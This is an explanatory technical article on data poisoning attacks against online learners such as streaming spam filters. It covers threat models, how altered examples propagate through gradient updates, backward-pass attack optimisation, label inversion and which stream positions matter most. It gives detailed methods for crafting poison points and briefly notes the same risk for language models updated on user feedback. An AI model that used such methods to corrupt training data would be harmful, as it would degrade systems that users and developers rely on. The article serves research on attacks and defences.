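# Data poisoning attacks against online gradient descent and streaming classifiers

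## Learners that update one example at a time, and what an attacker can do to them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds a few bad examples to a machine-learning system's training data, or corrupts a few good ones, so that ordinary training produces a worse model. Most research on the subject has assumed that the victim trains on the whole of a fixed data set. Many working systems, such as mail filters and malware scanners, instead learn from a stream. New labelled examples arrive continuously, one at a time or in small batches, and the system adjusts its current model a little for each one, then discards it. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) began the systematic study of poisoning in this setting, and most of the terms used below come from that paper.

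### A spam filter that learns from a stream

Suppose a spam filter rates each message from −1 to 1 on how much the text resembles advertising and on how well the recipient knows the sender. These two ratings form the feature vector $x$, and the label $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A binary linear classifier holds one weight per feature, computes the score $w^\top x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and uses its sign as the predicted label. With weights (1, −1), a message with features (0.8, −0.5) scores 1.3, so the filter marks it as spam.

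Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The logistic loss is

$$\ell(w,(x,y)) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right).$$

The loss is close to zero when the score is far on the correct side, and it grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side. Learners usually add a regulariser, here $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, which penalises large weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

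On a fixed data set, training means finding the weights that make the average loss over all the examples as small as possible, as Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, set out for the standard models. Online gradient descent (OGD) never solves that problem. At time $t$ it takes the current example and moves the weights a small step against the gradient:

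$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \lambda w_t\right).$$

The number $\eta_t$ is the step size. For the logistic loss the update works out as

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t + \eta_t\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_t w_t^\top x_t}}\;y_t x_t .$$

The learner shrinks the old weights slightly, then adds a multiple of the example. The fraction in the middle determines the size of that multiple. It is near 0 for an example the model already classifies correctly with a wide margin, and near 1 for one it gets badly wrong.

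That fraction makes poisoning efficient. With weights (1, −1), a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.4$, the genuine spam message above has a fraction of 0.21, and the update changes the weights to (0.977, −0.971). If a spammer instead gets an obvious spam message, with features (1, −1), into the stream under the label "legitimate", its fraction is 0.88 and the weights become (0.872, −0.872). Shrinkage moves each weight 0.04 toward zero in both cases. Apart from that, the genuine message raises the first weight by 0.017, while the mislabelled one lowers it by 0.088, about five times as much. An example that an attacker has altered or inserted in this way is called a poison point.

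### Three step-size schedules

The step-size schedule sets $\eta_t$ at each update. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three common schedules: constant, slow decay and fast decay. The last two columns below give the formulas' values under their settings for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with a stream of 400 examples, $\lambda = 0.4$, and updates numbered from 1.

| Schedule | Formula | $\eta_0$ | First step | 400th step |
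|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\eta_t = \eta_0$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | $\eta_t = \eta_0/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Fast decay | $\eta_t = \eta_0/(\lambda t)$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |

The value of $\eta_0$ was chosen so that each of the three learners exceeded 90% test accuracy on the clean stream, but the learners differ greatly in how much each example affects the model. Under fast decay, the first step is 400 times as large as the last.

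Poisoning a stream differs from poisoning a fixed data set in two ways. First, the order of the examples matters, so an attacker can gain by choosing which positions in the stream to attack. Second, the final weights do not minimise a loss over the data, so the attacker cannot use the equations that hold at a minimum, which earlier attacks relied on to compute the effect of a changed example. The attacker instead has to trace the change through every later update.

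### Goal, budget and feasible set

The attacker considered here wants to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker's objective $f(w)$ is the probability that a classifier with weights $w$ mislabels a fresh example from the same source as the clean data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) gives the example of a spammer who sends spam crafted to make a filter trained on the collected mail inaccurate. Other goals fit the same framework, such as making a recommender favour one firm's products.

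The budget $K$ is the maximum number of examples the attacker may alter or insert. Without a budget, the problem is uninteresting because the attacker could control the whole stream and train the model they want.

A budget alone is not enough, though, because larger examples cause larger updates. If the spammer could submit a message with features (1000, −1000) under the label "legitimate", the filter's weights would go from (1, −1) to roughly (−99, 99) in one update, and the filter would then accept almost everything it used to block. Analyses therefore define a feasible set, the set of examples that the learner accepts. Wang and Chaudhuri use the box in which every feature lies between −1 and 1, and their learner projects anything outside onto the box. The loss term of a single update can then move the weights by at most $\eta_t\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. This limit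 is about 0.14 for the two-feature filter, and it takes twelve copies of the (1, −1) poison message in a row, with no genuine mail in between, to reverse the signs of both weights.

The update depends on $x$ and $y$ only through their product, so a message with features (1, −1) labelled "legitimate" has the same effect as one with features (−1, 1) labelled "spam", and both lie in the box. An attacker who can edit features but not labels is therefore as strong as one who can edit both. Some defences remove this symmetry by using a tighter feasible set shaped around the clean examples of each class, which then also acts as a filter.

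### Which models count

An attack needs a score, and Wang and Chaudhuri define two. Write $T$ for the length of the stream. A semi-online attack aims to maximise

$$f(w_T),$$

the error of the last model only. This fits a provider who makes one pass over the collected mail and then ships the resulting filter. A fully-online attack aims to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t),$$

the accumulated error of every model along the way. It fits a filter that sorts mail while it learns, or, in their example, a tool that predicts stock prices and keeps adapting. In both cases the poisoned stream may differ from the clean one at no more than $K$ positions, all poison points must lie in the feasible set, and the weights must follow the OGD update. The two objectives can rank the same attack very differently. A burst of poison that wrecks the filter in March, and that ordinary mail has repaired by June,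 is worth nothing to a semi-online attacker whose stream ends in June and a good deal to a fully-online one.

### How much the attacker knows

Most attacks in this literature are white-box. Wang and Chaudhuri assume the attacker knows the entire stream in order, the type of model, the training algorithm and its settings, and any defence in place.

The usual objection is that real attackers know far less. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research is often too generous with the attacker. They found that published poisoning attacks also assume control over impractically large shares of the training data, and they note that most would fail at a company where outsiders can reach only 1% of it. However, they found that the assumptions behind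 all six attack types they examined, including poisoning, hold for some organisations.

Wang and Chaudhuri concede that the assumption is strong, but argue that earlier work shares it, that relying on secrecy is bad security practice, and that attackers can often reconstruct a model's parameters. For the last point they cite *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Reconstruction is simple when the model is a logistic regression and the service reports a confidence $p$ with each prediction. In that case $\log(p/(1-p))$ equals the score, which is linear in the unknown weights, so $d+1$ queries give enough equations to solve for $d$ weights and an intercept. With 650 queries in 70 seconds, the team copied a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. When a service returned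 only labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

This reply covers only part of the assumption, because queries can reveal the model's current weights but not the examples it will receive later. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) calls the 2018 attacker clairvoyant, meaning that it knows the examples still to come. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) adds that full knowledge of the future effectively turns the online problem into an offline optimisation, since the attacker has nothing left to predict. The paper calls the clairvoyant setting unrealistic and keeps it as an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve.

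The purpose of the analysis gives a better defence of the white-box assumption. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) do not limit what the adversary can observe, because they want a guarantee that holds against the worst possible adversary. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives a similar reason, that a defender should measure the strongest threat, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows even the parameter values at each training iteration. The assumption seems right for testing a defence, where overestimating the attacker is the safe mistake, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much damage a spammer will do. The clairvoyant results in particular are best read as upper limits on that damage.

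### The threat models differ

Papers on poisoned streams use the same terms for different kinds of attacker. The most confusing case involves two papers that share two authors. In one of them, Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper, the attacker knows the whole stream and replaces examples under both the semi-online and fully-online objectives. The two objectives differ only in which models count toward the attacker's goal.

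In the 2019 follow-up by Wang and colleagues, the attacker inserts examples, and the semi-online and fully-online settings differ in the attacker's power as well as its goal. The semi-online attacker knows the whole clean stream, may insert up to $K$ examples anywhere, and succeeds if the final weights are close to those of a chosen target model. In the experiments, the target is the clean model with every weight negated, which reverses every prediction, so the goal is still a collapse in accuracy. The fully-online attacker knows only the stream so far and can insert poison only at positions fixed in advance, as when a learner draws on an untrustworthy source at certain moments. It is scored by the sum of the learner's losses on the clean examples as they arrive, excluding errors on the poison points.

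The 2019 learner discards examples outside the feasible set instead of projecting them onto it, so a strict set makes it lose clean data. It uses a constant step size with no regulariser, and in the experiments it starts from zero weights. The 2018 learner starts from a classifier trained on separate clean data, so its attacker has to degrade a working classifier.

Replacing and inserting examples also differ. With a stream of 400 and a budget of 40, replacement leaves the learner 360 clean examples, while insertion leaves all 400 and lengthens the stream to 440. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) calls altering existing data "perhaps less realistic" because it requires a breach of the defender's database. This objection is somewhat weaker for streams. Zhang and colleagues argue that in e-commerce, where users generate the data, an attacker can fairly easily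 manipulate an item before it reaches the learner. A spammer, however, can send messages but normally cannot rewrite other people's.

Later work mostly drops the fixed budget. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every example but penalize each change. Margiotta and colleagues do the same for labels alone, which are easier to manipulate than inputs. Bose and colleagues are motivated by the case of a language model that its developers keep updating on user feedback. They assume that each incoming example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, roughly the share of malicious users.

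| Threat model | What the attacker does | Knowledge of the stream | Limit | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri, semi-online | Replaces examples at any position | All of it, including the future | $K$ examples | Error of the final model |
| Wang and Chaudhuri, fully-online | Replaces examples at any position | All of it, including the future | $K$ examples | Summed error of all models |
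| Wang and colleagues, semi-online | Inserts examples at any position | All of it, including the future | $K$ examples | Closeness of the final model to a target model |
| Wang and colleagues, fully-online | Inserts examples at positions fixed in advance | Up to the current step | $K$ positions | Summed loss on clean examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alters the current example | Up to the current step | A cost per alteration | Discounted sum of alteration costs and distance from the attacker's goal |
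| Margiotta and colleagues | Alters labels in the current batch | Past data; all of it for the clairvoyant benchmark | A cost per alteration | Discounted sum, dominated by where the model settles |
| Bose and colleagues | Supplies an example with probability $\epsilon$ at each step | Up to the current step, with the model's weights | $\epsilon$ and a set of permitted examples | Long-run average loss |

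The meaning of $K$ varies between papers. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a learner that receives whole tasks in sequence, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $M$ bounds the size of each attack. A budget of $K = 10$ there may cover thousands of examples.

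## How one altered example changes every later model

Each update in online gradient descent starts from the weights produced by the previous one. An attacker who alters one example therefore changes the next model directly and every later model indirectly. How much of the change remains in a later model depends on the updates in between.

### A stream with one weight

Suppose the stream consists of plain numbers $z_0, z_1, z_2, \dots$ and the learner keeps one weight $w$, its running estimate of their average. The loss on each number is $\frac12(w-z)^2$, which has the gradient $w-z$, and the step size is a constant 0.1. The update is

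$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,(w_t - z_t) = 0.9\,w_t + 0.1\,z_t .$$

Now the attacker raises $z_0$ by 1 and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The model $w_1$ rises by 0.1. Each update keeps 90% of the previous model, so $w_2$ rises by 0.09 and $w_3$ by 0.081. In general, raising $z_i$ by 1 raises $w_t$ by $0.1 \times 0.9^{\,t-i-1}$. This quantity is the position weight of example $i$ for model $t$. After 22 further updates, less than a tenth of the original effect remains.

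The 0.1 is the step size, which determines how much of the altered number enters the model. The 0.9 is 1 minus the product of the step size and the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. Here the curvature is 1. If it were 3, the altered number would enter with weight 0.3 and each later update would keep only 70% of its effect.

### The chain rule for many weights

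With many weights and many features, the same reasoning needs matrices. The Jacobian of an update is the matrix that lists how much each output moves per unit change in each input. With the examples numbered from 0, $x_i$ first affects $w_{i+1}$, and the chain rule gives its effect on any later model:

$$\frac{\partial w_t}{\partial x_i} = J_{t-1}\,J_{t-2}\cdots J_{i+1}\,D_i .$$

Here $D_i = \partial w_{i+1}/\partial x_i$ is the direct effect, which corresponds to the 0.1 in the one-weight case. Each $J_s = \partial w_{s+1}/\partial w_s$ is the Jacobian of one later update and corresponds to a factor of 0.9.

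Wang and Chaudhuri work out both kinds of Jacobian for regularised logistic regression. Write $q_s = 1/(1+e^{\,y_s w_s^\top x_s})$ for the fraction in the logistic update. The update is then $w_{s+1} = (1-\eta_s\lambda)w_s + \eta_s q_s y_s x_s$, and differentiating it gives the direct effect

$$\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i} = \eta_i\left[\,q_i y_i I - q_i(1-q_i)\,x_i w_i^\top\right]$$

and the factor for each later update

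$$\frac{\partial w_{s+1}}{\partial w_s} = (1-\eta_s\lambda)\,I - \eta_s\,q_s(1-q_s)\,x_s x_s^\top .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix.

The step size $\eta_i$ multiplies the direct effect, so an example that arrives when the step size is tiny can directly change the model only slightly. Inside the brackets, the term $q_i y_i I$ means that increasing a feature raises the matching weight if the label is +1 and lowers it if the label is −1. The term containing $x_i w_i^\top$ arises because changing the features also changes how wrong the model is about the example, and therefore the size of the update.

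The two parts can change a weight in opposite directions. For the genuine spam message from the earlier example, with features (0.8, −0.5), weights (1, −1) and a step size of 0.1, the $q_i y_i I$ part raises the first weight by 0.021 for each unit added to the advertising rating. But a higher rating also makes the message look more like spam, so the filter's error on it shrinks. This reduces the increase by 0.013, to 0.008. For the mislabelled message with features (1, −1), both parts lower the first weight, by 0.088 and 0.011 per unit, or about 0.099 in total.

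A poisoned example with larger features does not always change the model more. Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper on defences describes a case with a single weight at 0.5, a step size of 1 and no regulariser, where the attacker wants to raise the weight to 1 using examples labelled +1. One example with $x = 1.629$ is enough. Using only $x = 10$, the attacker needs at least 8 examples, and using only $x = 20$, at least 551, because the model already classifies such examples with near certainty and each one barely changes the weight. This happens only when the attacker pushes the weight further in its current direction. An attacker who pushes against the current weights benefits from larger features, up to the edge of the feasible set.

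In the factor for later updates, regularisation shrinks every earlier disturbance by the same proportion, $\eta_s\lambda$, while the curvature part acts only along the direction of the current example $x_s$. If a disturbance affects the weight on a feature that later mail never contains, only regularisation shrinks it. The strength of the curvature part is $q_s(1-q_s)$, which peaks at ¼ for an example on the decision boundary and falls toward zero for examples far on either side. In the running example, one more genuine message with features (0.8, −0.5) leaves 94.5% of a disturbance along its own direction and 96% of one at right angles to it, so most of the shrinkage comes from regularisation.

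*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect for language models. A text on quantum computing seen early in training has less influence on the final model if many similar texts follow it than if it remains one of the few on its subject. An attacker therefore benefits when later examples in the stream don't resemble the poisoned ones.

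### A factor of two in the 2018 appendix

Wang and Chaudhuri's appendix lists these formulas with $1-2\lambda\eta_s$ in place of $1-\lambda\eta_s$. Their experiments use the regulariser $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = 0.4$. Its gradient is $\lambda w$, so one update subtracts $\eta_s\lambda w_s$ from the weights, leaving $(1-\eta_s\lambda)w_s$. The factor $1-2\lambda\eta_s$ would be correct for the regulariser $\lambda\|w\|^2$. The preprint has only one version, so the mismatch remains there. The formulas and figures here use $1-\lambda\eta_s$.

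The difference becomes substantial over a long stream. With the constant step size of 0.005 and 399 later updates, regularisation alone leaves 45% of the first example's effect under $1-\lambda\eta_s$ and 20% under $1-2\lambda\eta_s$. If the attack code used the doubled factor against a learner that used the single one, the attacker underestimated the effect of altering early examples. The reported accuracies would still be valid, since they come from training on the poisoned stream, but the attack would have been somewhat weaker than it could be.

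### Why the offline shortcut fails

Attacks on fixed data sets avoid the long product. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain the standard method. A learner that trains to the minimum of its objective $\mathcal{L}$ ends at weights $\hat w$ where the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero. This is the simplest of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that hold at an optimum. The gradient is zero both before and after the attacker moves a poison point $x_c$ slightly, so its total change is zero:

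$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L} = 0 .$$

Solving this equation gives the effect of the poison point on the trained weights. The equation uses only the final weights, not the path training took to reach them. This requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight, which takes time cubic in the number of weights.

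A streaming learner stops wherever the last update leaves it, and the gradient of the total loss is generally not zero there. In the one-weight stream, the weight that minimises the average loss over three numbers is their mean, so raising any one of them by 1 moves the minimiser by ⅓, whatever the order. The streaming learner's $w_3$ instead moves by 0.081, 0.09 or 0.1 depending on which number changed, and it still contains 73% of the starting weight. No equation at the end point captures the effects of the order and the starting weight. Influence functions, a common tool for estimating how much each training example matters, also rely on the gradient being zero at the end point. As Wang, Song and colleagues point out, they give two identical examples the same score even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

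### One backward pass for all positions

The attacker needs the gradient of an objective $F(w_T)$ with respect to every example in the stream, to see which changes would help most. Multiplying out the chain separately for each position would repeat nearly all the work, since the chains for neighbouring positions differ by one factor. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore start from the end. The attacker first runs the learner through the stream and stores every $w_s$. Then, with $g_T = \nabla F(w_T)$, the attacker goes backwards:

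$$g_s = \left(\frac{\partial w_{s+1}}{\partial w_s}\right)^{\!\top} g_{s+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \left(\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} g_{i+1}.$$

The vector $g_s$ measures how much the objective would change if the weights at time $s$ changed slightly. In the one-weight case with three numbers and $F(w) = w$, the values are $g_3 = 1$, $g_2 = 0.9$ and $g_1 = 0.81$. Multiplying each value by the direct effect of 0.1 gives 0.1 for the last number, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.081 for the first.

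Each step multiplies a vector by a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the number of features, so the whole pass takes $O(Td^2)$ time, against $O(T^2d^2)$ for separate chains. For logistic regression even this is more than necessary. The matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a single outer product, so

$$g_s = (1-\eta_s\lambda)\,g_{s+1} - \eta_s\,q_s(1-q_s)\,(x_s^\top g_{s+1})\,x_s ,$$

which needs only $O(d)$ operations. For a stream of 400 examples with 50 features, that is on the order of 20,000 operations instead of a million. A fully-online attacker, who cares about every model along the way, needs just one change: adding $\nabla F(w_s)$ to $g_s$ at each step.

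After computing the gradients, the attacker moves the chosen examples a small step in the direction that increases the attack objective, projects them back into the feasible set, and runs the learner again. The attacker repeats these steps because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, while a finished poison point usually lies far from the original example. Choosing which positions in the stream to alter is a separate search problem.

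Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived a close relative of this recursion to find and remove harmful training examples. They consider stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train on small random batches, and estimate how the final weights would differ if training had skipped one example. Their estimate contains the same product of factors $I - \eta H$, one for each later update, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. They also avoid building $H$, since the calculation needs only its product with a vector. For strongly convex losses, which include regularised logistic regression, they prove a uniform bound on the error of the estimate if the steps are small enough. For non-convex losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

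The gap comes from the factors. In regularised logistic regression with moderate step sizes, every factor shrinks earlier disturbances. In a neural network, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and later updates enlarge earlier disturbances in those directions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, found that gradients through ordinary deep-network training are often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. They got useful gradients only after changing the training routine, for example by moving normalisation layers and scaling down the network's output. With these changes, their poisoning attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had cut it only to 91%. Their victim trains on a fixed data set, so the result shows that the recursion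 scales, but not yet how it performs on streams.

Memory is the other obstacle for large models, because the backward pass needs every intermediate model. Muñoz-González and colleagues recompute these models in reverse order by undoing each update, a method borrowed from research on tuning training settings. The recomputed models are only approximate, because the algorithm undoes each step with the gradient at the later weights instead of the earlier ones. Engstrom and colleagues object that even plain SGD is not reversible. They save a few models and rerun the training between them, so the number of stored models grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) still uses reversal against an anomaly detector that trains online, building the poison sequence one point at a time. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026)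 uses the backward pass offline to craft poison for regression models.

### Keeping the labels fixed

Gradient ascent works on quantities that can change gradually, but a label is either +1 or −1. Trying every labelling of 40 poison points would mean about a trillion cases. The attacker can avoid this search because $(x, y)$ and $(-x, -y)$ have the same effect on the logistic update. Optimising the features alone, with every label left as it is, can therefore still reach every model that changing the labels could. For example, ascent can push the features of the genuine spam message above from (0.8, −0.5) toward (−1, 1) while its label stays "spam". Wang and colleagues proved a corresponding result for inserted examples, that any poison sequence can be replaced by one of the same length that uses only the label +1 and yields the same model.

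The argument holds only if $-x$ is allowed whenever $x$ is. This is true when each feature can take any value from −1 to 1, but a word count cannot be negative, and neither can the constant feature of 1 that many classifiers use as an intercept. Fixing the labels therefore does restrict an attacker when the learner uses such features. Muñoz-González and colleagues also fix the label of each poison point, but for simplicity, starting from copies of training examples with the labels already flipped.

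### Inverting the labels

The attacker's true objective, the error rate, has no usable gradient. It stays constant as the weights move and jumps when an example crosses the decision boundary, and the attacker can only estimate it from samples. The attacker could instead maximise the average logistic loss on a held-out validation set, but Wang and Chaudhuri observe that this loss has local maxima at the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label and so misclassifies only about half the inputs in a balanced two-class problem.

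A validation set of two messages, one spam and one legitimate, shows why. Positive scores mean spam.

| Filter | Score on spam | Score on legitimate mail | Errors | Ordinary loss | Inverted objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | −3 | 0 of 2 | 0.10 | −6.10 |
| Constant ("legitimate") | −6 | −6 | 1 of 2 | 6.00 | −6.00 |
| Reversed | −2 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 4.25 | −0.25 |

The ordinary logistic loss is higher for the constant filter than for the reversed one, although the reversed filter makes twice as many errors, because the loss keeps growing as a score moves further to the wrong side. At the constant filter, the gradient from the misclassified spam message is about 400 times as large as the gradient from the correctly classified legitimate message, so gradient ascent uses the limited budget to make the existing error worse instead of causing a second one.

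Label inversion replaces each validation example $(x, y)$ with $(x, -y)$ and has the attacker maximise the negative of the loss on this inverted set:

$$\max \sum_{(x,y)} -\log\left(1 + e^{\,y\,w^\top x}\right),$$

with $y$ still the true label. The attacker is now fitting a model to wrong labels, just as a learner fits one to right labels. The pulls trade places, so that nearly all the force at the constant filter goes into the legitimate message, and the reversed filter scores far above the other two. There is also a general reason for the improvement. The ordinary loss is a convex function of the weights, and maximising a convex function can end at any of several corners of the region within reach. The inverted objective is concave in the weights and has no such separate peaks. The weights still depend on the poisoned features in a complicated way, however, so ascent on the features can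 get stuck all the same.

Wang and Chaudhuri present label inversion as new, but a year earlier Muñoz-González and colleagues had minimised the loss on a relabelled validation set to cause specific mistakes. In one experiment, they attacked a ten-class logistic regression trained offline on 1,000 handwritten digits, using a validation set of 8s relabelled as 3s. With fewer than 4% poison points, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%. In a two-class problem, relabelling every validation example makes their objective the same as label inversion. Label inversion is probably less necessary with more classes, since a classifier that always predicts the same class is already wrong on 90% of a balanced ten-class set, and Engstrom and colleagues obtained their CIFAR-10 result by maximising the ordinary loss.

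## How the step-size schedule decides which positions matter most

The chain of Jacobians gives the effect of changing any example, but only for one particular stream and run of the learner. We get a formula that depends only on the step sizes if we assume that the curvature of the loss is a constant $\mu$ and that the attacker can change an example's gradient by the same amount at every position in the stream.

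### The position weight for the final model

Number the examples from 1 to $T$, so that update $i$ uses example $i$ and step size $\eta_i$. As in the stream with a single weight, a change enters in proportion to its step size, and each later update $s$ keeps a share $1-\mu\eta_s$ of it. With changing step sizes, the position weight for the final model is

$$A_i = \eta_i \prod_{s=i+1}^{T} (1-\mu\eta_s).$$

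When step sizes fall over time, an early example enters with a larger step, but more updates follow it and shrink its effect. Comparing neighbours reveals which influence is stronger. Example $i$ outweighs example $i+1$ when $\eta_i(1-\mu\eta_{i+1}) > \eta_{i+1}$. Dividing both sides by $\eta_i\eta_{i+1}$ turns this into

$$\frac{1}{\eta_{i+1}} - \frac{1}{\eta_i} > \mu .$$

The position weight falls from one position to the next when the reciprocal of the step size grows by more than $\mu$ over that update, and rises when the reciprocal grows by less.

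With a constant step the reciprocal does not grow, so later examples always weigh more, however small the curvature. With steps $a/t$ the reciprocal is $t/a$ and grows by $1/a$ at every update. Early examples then dominate if $\mu a$ is below 1, and late ones if it is above 1. The product in the formula is roughly $(i/T)^{\mu a}$, which gives

$$A_i \approx \frac{a}{T^{\mu a}}\; i^{\,\mu a - 1}.$$

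When $\mu a = 1$, every example has the same weight, $a/T$. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the reciprocal of the step size grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so the position weight falls at the start of the stream and rises afterwards.

### The 2018 schedules in numbers

Wang and Chaudhuri's streams have 400 examples. If the curvature $\mu$ is 1, as in the stream of plain numbers, the final model is a weighted average of the starting weight and the 400 examples, so each position's weight can be read as a percentage. The value 1 is only an illustration. The regulariser alone contributes 0.4 to the curvature, and the data add an amount that varies with the direction.

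| Schedule | First example | Last example | First 40 examples | Last 40 examples | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.005 | 0.07% | 0.50% | 3.0% | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| Slow decay, $0.1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.23% | 0.50% | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Fast decay, $0.25/t$ | 6.1% | 0.06% | 38.1% | 2.6% | 18.2% |

Under the constant schedule, the last example weighs 7.4 times as much as the first. Under fast decay, the first weighs 97 times as much as the last. (The power-law approximation gives $400^{0.75}$, or 89.) Under slow decay, the last example weighs 2.2 times as much as the first, but the 25th weighs the least, at a fifth of the weight of the last. The first example outweighs every later example up to about position 208.

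For Spambase, a data set of real and junk e-mail, Wang and Chaudhuri used a constant step size of 0.01 and a fast-decaying one of $0.5/t$. The last example weighs 55 times as much as the first under the constant schedule, while the first weighs 23 times as much as the last under fast decay.

For an attacker who can poison 40 examples, the weight of a block matters more than the weight of any single position. Under slow decay, the last 40 examples together weigh 4.2 times as much as the first 40. This ratio is larger than the ratio for the last and first examples alone because the weights drop quickly after the first few examples.

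The slow-decay result is sensitive to the curvature. At $\mu = 0.4$, with only the regulariser acting, the lowest weight moves to position 156, and the first 40 examples have about 50% more total weight than the last 40. The two blocks have equal weight at a curvature of about 0.54. The same learner can therefore be more exposed to early poison in one direction and to late poison in another. In a spam filter with this schedule, the filter's weight for a word that is rare in ordinary mail has low curvature, so early poison changes it more than late poison does, while the weight for a common word is easier to change near the end.

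The constant $\eta_0$ in the fast-decay schedule $\eta_0/(\lambda t)$ matters as much as the schedule's shape. If $\eta_0$ were 1, $\mu a$ would be $\mu/\lambda$, which is at least 1 because the regulariser alone supplies a curvature of $\lambda$. No early example would then outweigh a later one. Wang and Chaudhuri set $\eta_0$ to 0.1, which lowers $\mu a$ to a tenth of $\mu/\lambda$, so early examples outweigh later ones in any direction with a curvature below 4.

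Stream length also affects how much more the first example weighs than the last. With slow decay and a stream of only 100 examples, the first would have 1.7 times the weight of the last. With fast decay and a stream of 40,000, it would have about 3,000 times the weight.

### Weights when every model counts

An attacker who wants to damage all the models along the way needs the sum of an example's effects on every model from update $i$ onward. With a constant step, the effects form a geometric series that adds up to

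$$\sum_{t=i}^{T} \eta\,(1-\mu\eta)^{t-i} = \frac{1-(1-\mu\eta)^{T-i+1}}{\mu}.$$

The summed weight is highest for the first example, which affects the most models. It stays fairly flat through the first half of the stream and drops to $\eta$ for the last example, which affects only one model. The sums for the other two schedules must be computed numerically. The table gives the summed weights for $\mu = 1$.

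| Schedule | Example 1 | Example 100 | Example 200 | Example 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| Slow decay | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| Fast decay | 32 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |

Early positions now matter most under all three schedules. The difference is much larger under decaying schedules, because their early steps are large and their later steps are too small to quickly erase the effect of the early ones.

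### Where the 2018 attacks struck

Wang and Chaudhuri used three search procedures to choose which examples to alter. One repeatedly altered the example with the largest gradient, one tried runs of consecutive examples, and one placed a share of the budget at the start and spread the rest evenly over the remaining stream. The table lists the positions these procedures selected most often. Where it lists two positions, the choice differed between data sets.

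| Schedule | Models that count | Largest gradient | Best run | Share of budget at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Final | End | End | 0 |
| Constant | All | Start or spread out | Start | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| Slow decay | Final | End | End | 0 |
| Slow decay | All | Start or spread out | Start | 0 or 0.75 |
| Fast decay | Final | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Fast decay | All | Start | Start | 0.75 |

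The position weights predict the best run in all six rows. The last column also fits, given the limits of that search. It could place 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the budget at the start but could not put everything at the end, so 0% at the start was the closest option to that.

Results differ between data sets only when the attack is judged on every model in the stream and the step size is constant or decays slowly. In these cases, the largest-gradient search concentrated its changes at the start on the synthetic data and Spambase, but spread them along the stream on the two image data sets (handwritten digits and footwear).

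The position weights alone cannot explain the spreading, because they count every unit of movement as equally harmful. Once a classifier mislabels nearly everything, pushing it further doesn't raise the error rate, and a small push to a good classifier may cause no mistakes. Under slow decay with $\mu = 1$, the first 40 examples make up 68% of the model after update 40, 14% after update 200 and 4% at the end. An attacker who uses the whole budget on those examples probably damages the early models more than necessary and barely affects the late ones.

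Wang and Chaudhuri also found that their attacks did more damage under fast decay than under the other two schedules, and that the final model seemed easier to attack than the whole series. To explain both findings, they conjecture that a learner is vulnerable when a classifier depends heavily on a few training points. Under fast decay, the classifier depends heavily on the first few points.

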